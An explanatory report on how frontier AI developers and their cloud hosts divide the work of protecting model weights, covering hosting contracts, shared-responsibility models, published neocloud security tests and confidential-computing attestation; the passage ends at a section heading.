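# How AI developers and their cloud providers divide the duty to protect frontier models

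## What AI developers keep on rented computers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Two of the largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, do most of that work on computers belonging to other companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A finished model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. At least two companies have to protect that file, because a thief could reach it through either the developer or the cloud provider, also called the host. The developer controls the model and most of the software around it. The host owns or operates the machines and usually also controls building access, power and the network. How the two share the work of protection, and who pays when it fails, depends on contracts, incentives and law as much as on engineering.

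### Weights, checkpoints and copies

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, which start out random. During a training run, thousands of chips process text and other data for weeks or months and adjust the weights slightly, over and over, until the model's predictions are good. Chips fail often in a cluster of that size, so the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and restarts from the last one after a crash. A checkpoint from late in the run is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and one from before the developer's safety training may be worth more.

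Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. This requires having the weights in the chips' memory, so every site that serves a model holds at least one complete copy, and a busy site holds many.

According to RAND (2024), an American research organization, the weights deserve more protection than anything else a developer has, because most of what makes a model expensive ends up in them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Somebody who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the weights. The thief can then run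 the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which RAND expected to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. But a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours, and data centers have much faster links. The size of the weights helps defenders only if someone is watching outgoing traffic, and on rented machines it isn't obvious who does this.

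Much of cloud security practice was developed to protect customer data such as card numbers, passwords and medical records. Thieves who copy customer data or model weights leave the original in place, but stolen customer data can often be made less useful. Banks reissue cards and users change passwords, though medical records keep more of their value. A developer whose weights are stolen cannot alter the thief's copy or switch it off. Because the developer's own copy keeps working, customers notice nothing, and the developer may not notice either. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, but a model that is a year out of date is still a concern if it can help people build weapons.

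RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two were a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Before the leaks, both companies had given copies to outsiders.

### Who hosts whom in late 2026

The best evidence on hosting comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which the company filed in October and amended in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that, as of the November 10 amendment, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running as far as 2045. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so outsiders learn about its hosts from suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI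 and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the amounts in those sources to $730.4 billion.

Some hosts are hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), the largest general cloud providers. Others are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave. SpaceX, the rocket company, joined the market after it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer.

The dollar amounts below measure different things. Anthropic's figures for the three hyperscalers are minimums that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic will owe less if the agreements end early (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The CoreWeave deal is the least documented. Cape Fear Advisors, in the newsletter analysis *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found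 it in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings. The figure for OpenAI and Amazon is AIStockWire's $248 billion for both developers minus Anthropic's share. OpenAI's newest host on the list is TensorWave, a small provider that uses AMD chips. Dina (2026) reported on it in November in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

| Developer | Host | Size | Term and exit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
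| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029; 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Zinner |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | reportedly $6.8 billion | several years | Cape Fear Advisors |
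| OpenAI | Oracle | about $300 billion | no cancellation terms disclosed | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | no cancellation terms disclosed | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about $138 billion | no cancellation terms disclosed | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | OpenAI can cancel part | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts | six years | Dina |

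Spending is also a poor guide to where the weights are. Even a small contract for inference puts a complete copy of a model on the host's machines. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different chips across its providers. That lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. It probably also means that several hosts hold the same model at once, so a thief needs to break into only one of them.

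Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has grown fastest. In early May 2026 Anthropic took all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed the price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) totals at nearly $45 billion. By October the companies had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Either company can give 90 days' notice to end the deal's two agreements, after January 2027 for one and after March 2027 for the other.

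SpaceX asked for the short notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, quotes Musk, who wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers if Anthropic left.

At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would receive about $37 billion a year. Sean estimated that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums total roughly $34 billion a year if each is spread evenly over its contract. Anthropic may well spend more than those minimums, so the comparison is loose, but SpaceX is clearly not a marginal host. It is not a neutral host either, because it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents, according to the prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May. But SpaceX also has a good deal to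 lose, since Anthropic brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Both developers are also leasing data centers more directly. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Anthropic's program, Anthropic Direct, involves $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases. Developer and host are still separate, because under Anthropic Direct, Forlini noted, outside partners secure the sites and the power and continue to manage the data centers. Anthropic gets more control over the machines, but another company's staff still work on site.

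Google is the main contrast to developers that rent their computers. It trains its Gemini models and owns the data centers in which it runs them, so one management decides how much to spend on the model's software defenses and how much on guards, locks and network monitoring. If someone steals the weights from those data centers, Google cannot blame a cloud provider. But Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month according to Stanciuc. If it keeps Gemini weights on those machines, it relies partly on SpaceX to protect them.

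### Three kinds of rental

"Renting computers" covers arrangements that give the host very different positions relative to the weights.

With bare metal, the customer rents whole physical machines and installs almost all the software, starting with the operating system. The host keeps control of the building, the power, the network and the small management processors that let its technicians restart or repair a machine remotely.

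Customers who rent virtual machines rely on more of the host's software. The host runs a program called a hypervisor on each physical machine to divide the hardware into simulated computers, which customers can use much like real ones. Everything a customer runs on them, including the model, depends on software that the host wrote and updates.

In a managed model service, the developer supplies its model to the cloud provider instead of renting computers to run it. For example, a bank that uses Amazon's cloud can send questions to Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon runs the model on its own machines and bills the bank. Copies of the weights therefore have to be in Amazon's own regions, which are groups of data centers that each serve customers in one part of the world. Amazon has commercial reasons to add regions, since customers want fast answers and often want their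 data to stay in one country. Each new region that runs the model itself requires at least one more copy of the weights.

Two companies can have more than one of these relations with each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing capacity to Anthropic and own shares in it. Zinner reported that they also buy its models for their own use or products. So Anthropic can be Amazon's tenant when it trains a model and Amazon's supplier when Amazon sells access to that model, and different people hold the keys in each case. The dollar figures in the table do not separate the kinds of rental, so they are hard to use as a measure of exposure.

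### State attackers

A state attacker is a government, or a group that a government directs, that uses large resources and a lot of patience to attack a company. RAND observed that discussions of commercial security often leave out high-priority operations by nation-states, and argued that frontier models are too important to national security for that omission. Unlike most criminals, a state attacker can place an employee at a company years in advance, tamper with equipment on its way to a data center, or hold a secret software flaw in reserve for a single target. If one of a developer's five hosts is easier to enter than the developer's own offices, the attacker has good reason to target the host instead.

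### RAND's five security levels

To give developers and governments a common vocabulary, RAND defined five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, after interviewing 32 experts, including 8 senior security staff from frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists. Each level should stop a different class of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy opportunities, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. The classes are points on a continuum, so a company just short of SL4 still has some defense against states. RAND wrote its measures for AI organizations to implement themselves, which fits Google fairly well because it runs its own data centers. A developer that rents can't vet another company's technicians or put guards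 on a building it doesn't run, so to reach the higher levels it needs its hosts to do part of the work at every site where the weights are.

### Four questions about responsibility

Cloud providers and developers both talk about who is "responsible" for security, but the word can refer to whoever must act, is able to act, answers to the public, or bears the loss. For example, the statement that "physical security is the provider's responsibility" specifies only who must act.

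Suppose a technician at a host's data center takes money from a foreign intelligence service and copies a checkpoint. The contract probably makes the host responsible for preventing this, since the host would screen staff and control access to the machines. The host could have watched the technician more closely, and the developer could have encrypted the checkpoint and kept the key elsewhere. Reporters and legislators will mostly question the developer, because its name is on the model and people remember its published safety policies. The developer loses part of its lead over competitors, and the host may lose a customer and whatever the contract makes it pay. If someone then uses the stolen model for a cyberattack, the victims bear the largest loss, though they had no part in the contract and could not have prevented the theft.

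## How the security duties are divided, layer by layer

Each large cloud provider publishes a list, known in the industry as a shared-responsibility model, of the security tasks it performs and those it leaves to customers. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides up the machines. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes whatever they install there and their firewall settings.

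"Shared" is a slightly misleading word for these duties, because each company does a separate job. AWS calls patching a shared task, for example, but AWS fixes flaws in its own infrastructure while the customer fixes flaws in its own operating system and applications. Customers evaluate AWS's part using compliance documents that AWS supplies.

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides similar tasks according to how much the customer rents. A company with its own data center does everything. If it rents computers, Microsoft takes over the building, the physical network and the machines. If it rents a platform for running applications, Microsoft also manages the operating system. With finished software such as Microsoft 365, the customer is responsible only for its data, devices, accounts and identities, which remain its responsibility under every arrangement.

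Weights are data, so under this scheme a developer would always be responsible for its own. But Microsoft also has a version for AI, which makes whoever runs the AI platform responsible for safeguarding the weights, even if that is Microsoft. The two documents therefore differ on who is responsible for the same file, and the AI version fits managed model services better.

The neocloud CoreWeave provides tested machines with working chips, drivers and network connections, and the customer manages what runs on them. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for the company's cloud partners, also assigns duties to the end user, such as securing the data that an application generates.

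CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* calls the model "a tool to help communicate the distinction" between the two sides' responsibilities, which is a fair description of all these lists. They help an engineer work out whom to call about a problem, but they are not promises to pay, and contracts often cap what a company owes. CoreWeave also makes the client responsible for anything within the client's "absolute control." This clearly covers the client's own code, but it is less clear how it applies to software that CoreWeave supplies and the client decides when to install.

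### From the building to the weights

The host is responsible for the building and its staff under all three kinds of rental. CoreWeave describes fenced, unmarked buildings with guards around the clock, cameras at the access points and biometric checks for employees. It also rents space in other companies' data centers and requires those companies to follow the same two industry security standards it does. Oracle's *Security Overview* describes criminal background checks and checks of previous employment, but neither would detect a technician whom a foreign intelligence service bribes after hiring.

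Firmware is the software built into chips, drives and network cards, and it starts before the operating system. Bare-metal customers have full access to the machine, so one customer could alter the firmware and leave malicious code for the next. Oracle therefore reinstalls known-good firmware on its servers between customers. With virtual machines, only the host manages the firmware. The host also keeps control of the management controllers, which are processors it uses for remote repairs.

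The host runs the network's cables and switches, while the customer decides which connections to allow to its own systems. The host also has to keep customers apart from one another. Hosts that rent virtual machines can use the hypervisor for part of this. CoreWeave has no hypervisor, so it relies on small computers inside the network cards, which run independently of the machine's main operating system.

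Neoclouds decide whether to use virtual machines partly for commercial reasons. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of AI clouds by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that nearly all CoreWeave customers use whole machines, so CoreWeave has little reason to split them. Nebius and Crusoe, two other neoclouds, don't split their machines either, but they still use virtual machines because these start faster and help separate customers on the network.

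Providers of "bare metal" services differ in who is responsible for the operating system. Oracle's bare-metal customers own and must patch all the software from the operating system up. CoreWeave supplies the operating system image and chip drivers, and its standard clusters come with security software from CrowdStrike. A developer on that service therefore has two other companies' software underneath its own, though a large customer may be able to negotiate a different arrangement. CoreWeave also runs the central part of the cluster software, which assigns jobs to machines, and automatically reverses any changes customers make to the components it manages.

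For data in a customer's storage, CoreWeave states that it "doesn't organize, protect, or clean it up" and looks at it only when critical operations require that. Developers can encrypt what they store. CoreWeave scheduled a limited release for late 2026 of a system that keeps the encryption key in the customer's own vault and lets the customer cut off access. That would help protect stored checkpoints, but it does less for a running model, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Keeping the host out at that point requires confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in use.

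In the table, "both" means that each party has duties at that layer. The last column covers Amazon Bedrock. AWS doesn't describe every layer of Bedrock, so some entries in that column are inferences from AWS's ownership of the accounts where the models run.

| Layer | Bare metal | Virtual machines | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Host | Host | Host |
| On-site staff | Host | Host | Host |
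| Chips and firmware | Host, though the developer may be able to alter firmware | Host | Host |
| Management controllers | Host | Host | Host |
| Network | Both: host runs it, developer sets rules for its own systems | Both, in the same way | Host |
| Virtualization | Usually none | Host | Host |
| Operating system | Developer at Oracle; both at CoreWeave | Developer for its own system, host for the one beneath | Host |
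| Cluster software | Developer at Oracle; both at CoreWeave | Developer or both, depending on the service | Host |
| Encryption keys | Both: host offers storage and tools, developer chooses who holds the keys | Both, in the same way | Host |
| Identities | Both: host runs the login system, developer grants access | Both, in the same way | Host and its own customers |
| Logs | Both: each records its own layers | Both, in the same way | Host |
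| Weights | Developer | Developer | Host, once the developer has delivered a copy |

### Tasks that fall between the parties

In layers where both companies have duties, a task can go undone even though each company does everything on its own list. Suppose an attacker steals an engineer's login from the developer and copies a checkpoint. The provider's login system has worked correctly, and the provider sees an authorized user reading a file. The developer gave that engineer access and is the only party likely to know that the copy is unusual. Google Cloud concedes that incident management is "often overlooked" and that the two sides' responsibilities for it are hard to define. Investigators often need the provider's help even when the cause was a password stolen from the customer.

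Network isolation has the same difficulty. In 2019, a thief took customer data that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, later told Congress that AWS could not know for certain whether a firewall was misconfigured, because only the customer knows what it intended, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Outgoing traffic is even harder to judge, because a developer with several hosts has good reasons to send terabytes of weights from one to another, and a theft could look like one more transfer. CoreWeave lists perimeter monitoring as its own task and firewall policy as the customer's. To recognize a theft, the host would need to know which transfers to expect, but none of the published lists requires the developer to tell it.

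If the host stores the encryption keys, the developer depends on the host's records to learn who used them. If the developer stores them, its vault has to answer many automatic requests from the host's machines, and someone has to notice any that come from a thief. Intrusions can also be hard to spot because the logs are divided. An intruder who enters through a management controller and then moves into the operating system leaves part of the trail in the host's logs and the rest in the developer's, and each part may look harmless on its own.

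Sometimes the provider's and customer's systems wait for each other. CoreWeave describes a case in which a hardware fault keeps crashing a customer's program and the customer's software keeps restarting it. CoreWeave's system counts the program as active and postpones the repair, so the machine stays out of service until the customer deletes the program or marks it as safe to interrupt. This is a maintenance problem, but security updates that wait for running work could get stuck in much the same way.

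### When the host runs the model for its own customers

A managed model service reverses these roles, because the developer is the host's supplier. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the AWS team that runs Bedrock owns one account per model developer in each region where the service runs. When a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in those accounts. The developer can't access these accounts, so it can't see Bedrock's logs or the customers' prompts and answers.

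That is good for customers' privacy, but it also means that Anthropic would have to rely on AWS to tell it if someone copied Claude's weights out of Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" design, with exceptions for particular models. The description appears in a discussion of what customers send and receive, and is not a promise to Anthropic about the weights.

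Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are an exception. Anthropic requires that humans be able to review how people use these models, and AWS does the reviewing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and doesn't share them with Anthropic.

The terms were different only months earlier. When Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had given customers' security teams no warning. AWS now uses its own review instead. The two companies can evidently change how they divide duties quickly, so any table like the one above is provisional.

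With other services, the developer operates the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes another way to buy Claude through Amazon, in which Anthropic operates the model and AWS handles logins and billing. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Anthropic operates both hosting options in Microsoft's Foundry service, one on Microsoft's machines and the other on what it calls Anthropic infrastructure. Foundry customers can get Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, only with the second option. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, and its infrastructure may include rented machines. Still, Amazon's role differs from Microsoft's, because AWS operates Fable models in accounts that Anthropic can't enter.

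### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 providers

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, provides the best public evidence on how well neoclouds carry out their security duties. From April to July, the firm tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for configuration mistakes and publicly known flaws, some disclosed more than three years earlier. It found many of both without developing any new attacks.

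They mainly criticized designs in which a single mistake or unpatched flaw was enough to expose other customers. Some providers kept customers apart only with containers, which package programs but share one operating system and are weaker barriers than virtual machines. Others passed machines from one customer to the next without rebuilding them. At one provider, each customer's monitoring dashboard displayed only that customer's data, but the access token behind it could read everyone's.

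In the worst case, the cluster software was more than two years out of date, and customers shared parts of it that the software's own documentation recommends keeping separate. In an afternoon, the testers used two of their own accounts to build a demonstration in which one customer ran code on another customer's system. A real company was selling access to open models on the same system, and an attacker there could have read its users' prompts and possibly changed the answers.

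Elsewhere the problem was the network that connects the chips. On one cluster the testers could see 532 machine names and endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers. On another they could see 80 machines, and the provider held a single key that gave it full control of every machine in the cluster. A thief who got such a key from the provider would not need to break into the developer's systems.

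The exposed information belonged to banks, telecom companies, universities, research institutions and AI labs. One provider exposed data from the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies. Much of what the testers saw was metadata, such as project names and how busy the chips were. Leaking metadata is far less serious than leaking weights, though it would help an attacker choose a target. The ability to run code on another customer's system is more serious, because an attacker could reach any weights there.

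Every provider either confirmed its fix in writing or had SemiAnalysis verify it, and all met the 90-day deadline. The provider in the intelligence-agency case took less than a week. Others were slow or confrontational, and SemiAnalysis then warned their customers and investors. Only a few of the neoclouds had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

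Frontier developers seem to know about these problems. Nanos and colleagues report that these developers use bare-metal clusters, require that no system trust another by default, and generally give the neocloud's operators only read access. Bare metal removes other customers and the host's hypervisor from the machine, but the model still depends on the host's firmware, management controllers and network. Bare metal can also create a problem because, by default, the computers inside NVIDIA's network cards trust the machine's administrator, who on bare metal is the customer. The testers checked only a few providers for this and found at least one machine on which a customer could reach the card's controls. Changes to the card survive when the provider reinstalls the server's software, so the next customer could inherit them.

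It is unclear how much the tests show about the security of frontier models. Nanos and colleagues left most providers unnamed, so readers can't check whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's hosts did badly. They barely covered the hyperscalers, though they found that Microsoft's Azure met the minimum versions for some container software but not for the NVIDIA driver. SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry and could benefit from a dramatic result. Most of the failures were in the barriers between customers on shared systems, which matter less to a developer that takes a whole cluster. The findings on slow patching and network cards are probably more relevant to frontier developers. One provider blamed a missing protection on its hurry to get the test machines ready, and hosts adding capacity for frontier developers are under similar time pressure.

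### The argument for specialized hosts

Developers would not necessarily be safer in their own data centers. Microsoft argues that companies with their own data centers tend to have limited money for security and leave some tasks undone, so they benefit from handing routine tasks to a specialist. A frontier developer has more money than a typical company, but it would still have to hire guards, screen technicians and inspect hardware at every site while racing to train its next model. A hyperscaler already has staff dedicated to these tasks.

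Scale also lets a hyperscaler spread the cost of a defense over all its customers, and one repair to its infrastructure protects everyone who uses it. Oracle has a hardware security group that designs components for its servers. Microsoft and Google pay outside researchers six-figure sums for the most serious flaws, according to Nanos and colleagues. A provider that sees attacks on thousands of customers is also more likely to recognize the next one.

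Providers have strong commercial reasons to use these advantages. Rich (2024), in *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, argues that a breach affecting most of a provider's customers could destroy its business, and that the provider's name appears in headlines even when a customer made the mistake. In Rich's account, this pressure leads to safer products. For example, AWS has added settings that block public access to stored files and would have made the Capital One theft harder. Barak Engel, a security consultant quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, considered lawsuits a stronger pressure because large providers have a lot of money. Lawsuits matter less if the contract caps what a customer can recover.

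This argument is convincing for the hyperscalers, at least against ordinary criminals, but much less so for neoclouds, which have had less time to build security teams. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid outsiders to find flaws. The argument also compares cloud providers with average companies, and a provider can be far better than average and still fall short of RAND's SL4, the security level for defending against attacks by leading states.

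### A known flaw in shared software

Specialization works best when each company can finish its task alone, but patching often needs both. In 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in the software that lets containers use its chips. The flaw let a malicious container take full control of the system it ran on. A year later, Nanos and colleagues found that it could still be exploited at several providers. They gained control of a virtual machine and went no further, so the virtual machine still separated them from the physical server. A bare-metal server lacks this second barrier, though it usually has no other customer on it.

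Now suppose someone publishes a similar flaw in the operating system image that CoreWeave supplies. Attackers can read about it on the same day as defenders. CoreWeave prepares a corrected image, but the customer has to start the upgrade and then restart the machines. The customer can postpone each restart until the work on that machine has finished. CoreWeave warns that the process can take more than an hour and recommends restarting machines in small batches. Customers who want to restart 50 or more at a time have to contact support.

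A large developer's cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight to a machine, has 12,500 machines. Restarting them all in batches of 49, at an hour per batch, would take more than ten days around the clock. CoreWeave could presumably arrange something faster for such a customer. But a training run uses thousands of machines together, so the developer would have to interrupt the run or leave the flaw unpatched until the run ended, which could take weeks.

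Hyperscalers' customers face the same choice. Microsoft's *Apply security and kernel updates to Linux nodes in Azure Kubernetes Service* explains that Azure automatically installs security updates on these nodes but does not restart them, and some updates are incomplete until the nodes are restarted.

If a thief uses the flaw on the fifth day, CoreWeave can rightly say that it released a fix promptly. The developer can rightly answer that the flaw was in CoreWeave's software and that stopping the run would have wasted a lot of expensive computing time. CoreWeave could force the restart, but it upgrades customers without their decision only when the old version reaches the end of its life, and a serious flaw can appear long before that. Each company also has some reason to hope that the other's defenses will hold in the meantime.

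The conflict is smaller where the same company installs the patches and chooses when to do it. On Bedrock, AWS does both and can presumably send requests to other machines during a restart. On bare metal, such as Oracle's, the developer does both for its own operating system, but the host still has to patch the firmware, switches and network cards, and it needs the developer to accept the downtime.

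## Whether the host can be kept from reading the weights

A developer authorizes certain people, such as some of its own engineers, to read or copy the weights, but it doesn't decide who can reach the machines. Some of a host's employees have physical or administrative access without that authorization. Physical access means being able to touch the machine, and administrative access means controlling what runs underneath the developer's software, such as the hypervisor or the management controllers. A developer's list of authorized users can therefore be short and accurate while many more people could get at the weights. One question in a dispute over Anthropic's security policy is whether to count those people.

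Administrative access can be enough to read the weights on an ordinary rented server. According to *Security Model*, a guide for customers of the AI developer Cohere, the company that supplies the machines "can read anything in host memory" unless confidential computing prevents it. A provider of bare-metal servers has no hypervisor through which to read memory, but it still controls the servers' management controllers and the building that houses them.

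Encrypting the stored weights doesn't protect them while the model is running. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they aren't yet practical at the scale of AI models. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere on the host's premises. Confidential computing is meant to limit this to as small a part of the system as possible and prevent the host from reading them there.

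### From an encrypted file to a running model

Confidential computing runs a program inside an enclave, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the enclave, since an administrator could use them to watch the program run.

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a rented server with these features. The developer encrypts the weights on its own machines and uploads the encrypted file to the host's storage. It puts the key in a key-management service, which grants or refuses requests to use the key.

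The host then starts an enclave containing a small program that can load and run models. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software, from the start-up code to that program. Any change to the software changes its fingerprint.

The next step is attestation. The hardware puts the fingerprints and a temporary public key from the enclave in a document, then signs it with a private key that only genuine hardware should have. The enclave sends the document to the key-management service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the developer's approved list. If they match, the service encrypts the model's key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The message passes through the host's machines, but only the enclave can decrypt it.

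The program in the enclave can now decrypt the weights and run the model. But the AI chip is separate from the server's main processor, so it needs its own protection. In some designs, the AI chip decrypts the weights itself. In others, the main processor decrypts them inside its enclave and encrypts them again before sending them to the AI chip, so the developer has to trust both devices.

| Step | What the developer learns or gains | Whom it still has to trust |
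|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | A thief can't use the stored file without the key | Whoever holds the key, and anyone with an unencrypted copy |
| Measured start-up | A record of which software started | Whoever checked that software for flaws, and the maker of the measuring hardware |
| Attestation | Proof that genuine hardware made the record | Whoever guards the signing keys, and the authors of the firmware |
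| Releasing the key | Only an enclave running approved software receives it | The administrators of the key-management service |
| Decrypting inside the chip | The host's ordinary software can't read the weights | The chip makers, and whoever controls the building |

An enclave program with a matching fingerprint could still contain a flaw, or whoever built it could have added a way to copy the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developer and host each build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical. The developer also has to withdraw its approval of old versions. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, and that version would pass attestation and receive the key.

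### Who holds the key

A system can include all these steps and still leave the host able to decrypt the weights. The easiest place to keep the key is the cloud provider's own key-management service, which often already supports enclaves. But the provider runs that service, so it could bypass the rules that restrict the key to the enclave and use the key itself. A thief who takes over the developer's administrator account could also change those rules and request decryption from outside the enclave.

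The developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines, as CoreWeave's planned customer vault would allow. The developer then has to build a secure key service, check attestation documents correctly and protect the connection to the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two of these tasks as potentially difficult.

The key can also stay inside the enclave where it is created, so that no administrator ever holds it. RAND's SL4 and SL5, the security levels meant to stop state attackers, effectively require this. The arrangement is awkward in practice because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

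The value of an attestation also depends on who signs it. If the enclave uses Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware, the signature comes from a company other than the host. Amazon's Nitro System is Amazon's own design, so a developer that relies on it is checking Amazon partly with evidence from Amazon. Amazon built Nitro to give its operators no access to customers' data and guarantees this in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. That is considerably better than an unsupported promise, but the developer still relies on a contract and another company's inspection.

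### What providers offer for training clusters

Most of this work concerns inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their paper. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI are building confidential inference on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are building it on AWS. It lists confidential pre-training, the long first stage of training, among the projects that others could still take up.

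Training is harder to protect because thousands of chips constantly exchange partial results, and a single unprotected link can expose those results. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, is the largest step so far. It encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, and VentureBeat calls it the first system to provide confidential computing for a whole rack. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need nearly 1,400 such racks. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA also offers encryption for network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. The main parts of a confidential cluster may therefore now exist, but somebody would still have to combine them, check every rack's attestation and check again whenever the host replaced a part.

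Tech Edition lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceX's AI business among the clouds adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Google isn't on the list, although it has used the technology since at least 2025, when Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* announced confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's H100 chip. Google advertised them for both inference and training, but the machine type it named has only one H100, which is far too little for a frontier model.

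Google's own chips show the same gap between small and large systems. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the forthcoming TPU 8tx as a chip for confidential inference that also suits "small-scale training." Google makes no similar claim about the confidentiality of the TPU 8t, its chip for large-scale training, which comes in groups of 9,600.

It is also unclear how much protecting a training run would slow it down. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) cite a delay of about 10–20% for confidential inference and write that most inference therefore runs without this protection. They propose a faster software defense, so they have some reason to stress the delay. The figure is also for answering requests, and it may not apply to training or to NVIDIA's newest racks. If it did, a 100-day training run would take 110 to 120 days, a long delay for a developer racing its competitors.

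Jain and colleagues argue that weights are more exposed during inference than during training. Weights in training keep changing and stay in a few closely managed clusters, whereas a finished model sits unchanged for long periods in the memory of many rented machines. This is a good reason to protect inference first. But late checkpoints are valuable too, so a state attacker that cannot read the weights on the inference servers can look for the training cluster instead.

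### Apple's checks on Google

Apple has gone further than most tenants in checking its host. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute, the system that runs AI requests from its devices, to machines in Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Apple can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can delete them unnoticed, so a server that someone slipped into the fleet should stand out. Apple also requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data. As InfoQ (2026) explains, compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would therefore not break the chain of checks.

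Google had to cooperate for this to work. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google together built open-source software for the host's side of the machines so that outsiders can inspect it. The system runs only inference, and Apple wants to protect its users' data rather than model weights, but the same methods could protect weights on an inference server. InfoQ reports that no other cloud customer tracks a provider's hardware this independently, though Anthropic and OpenAI spend enough with their hosts that they could probably obtain similar terms.

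### Physical attacks

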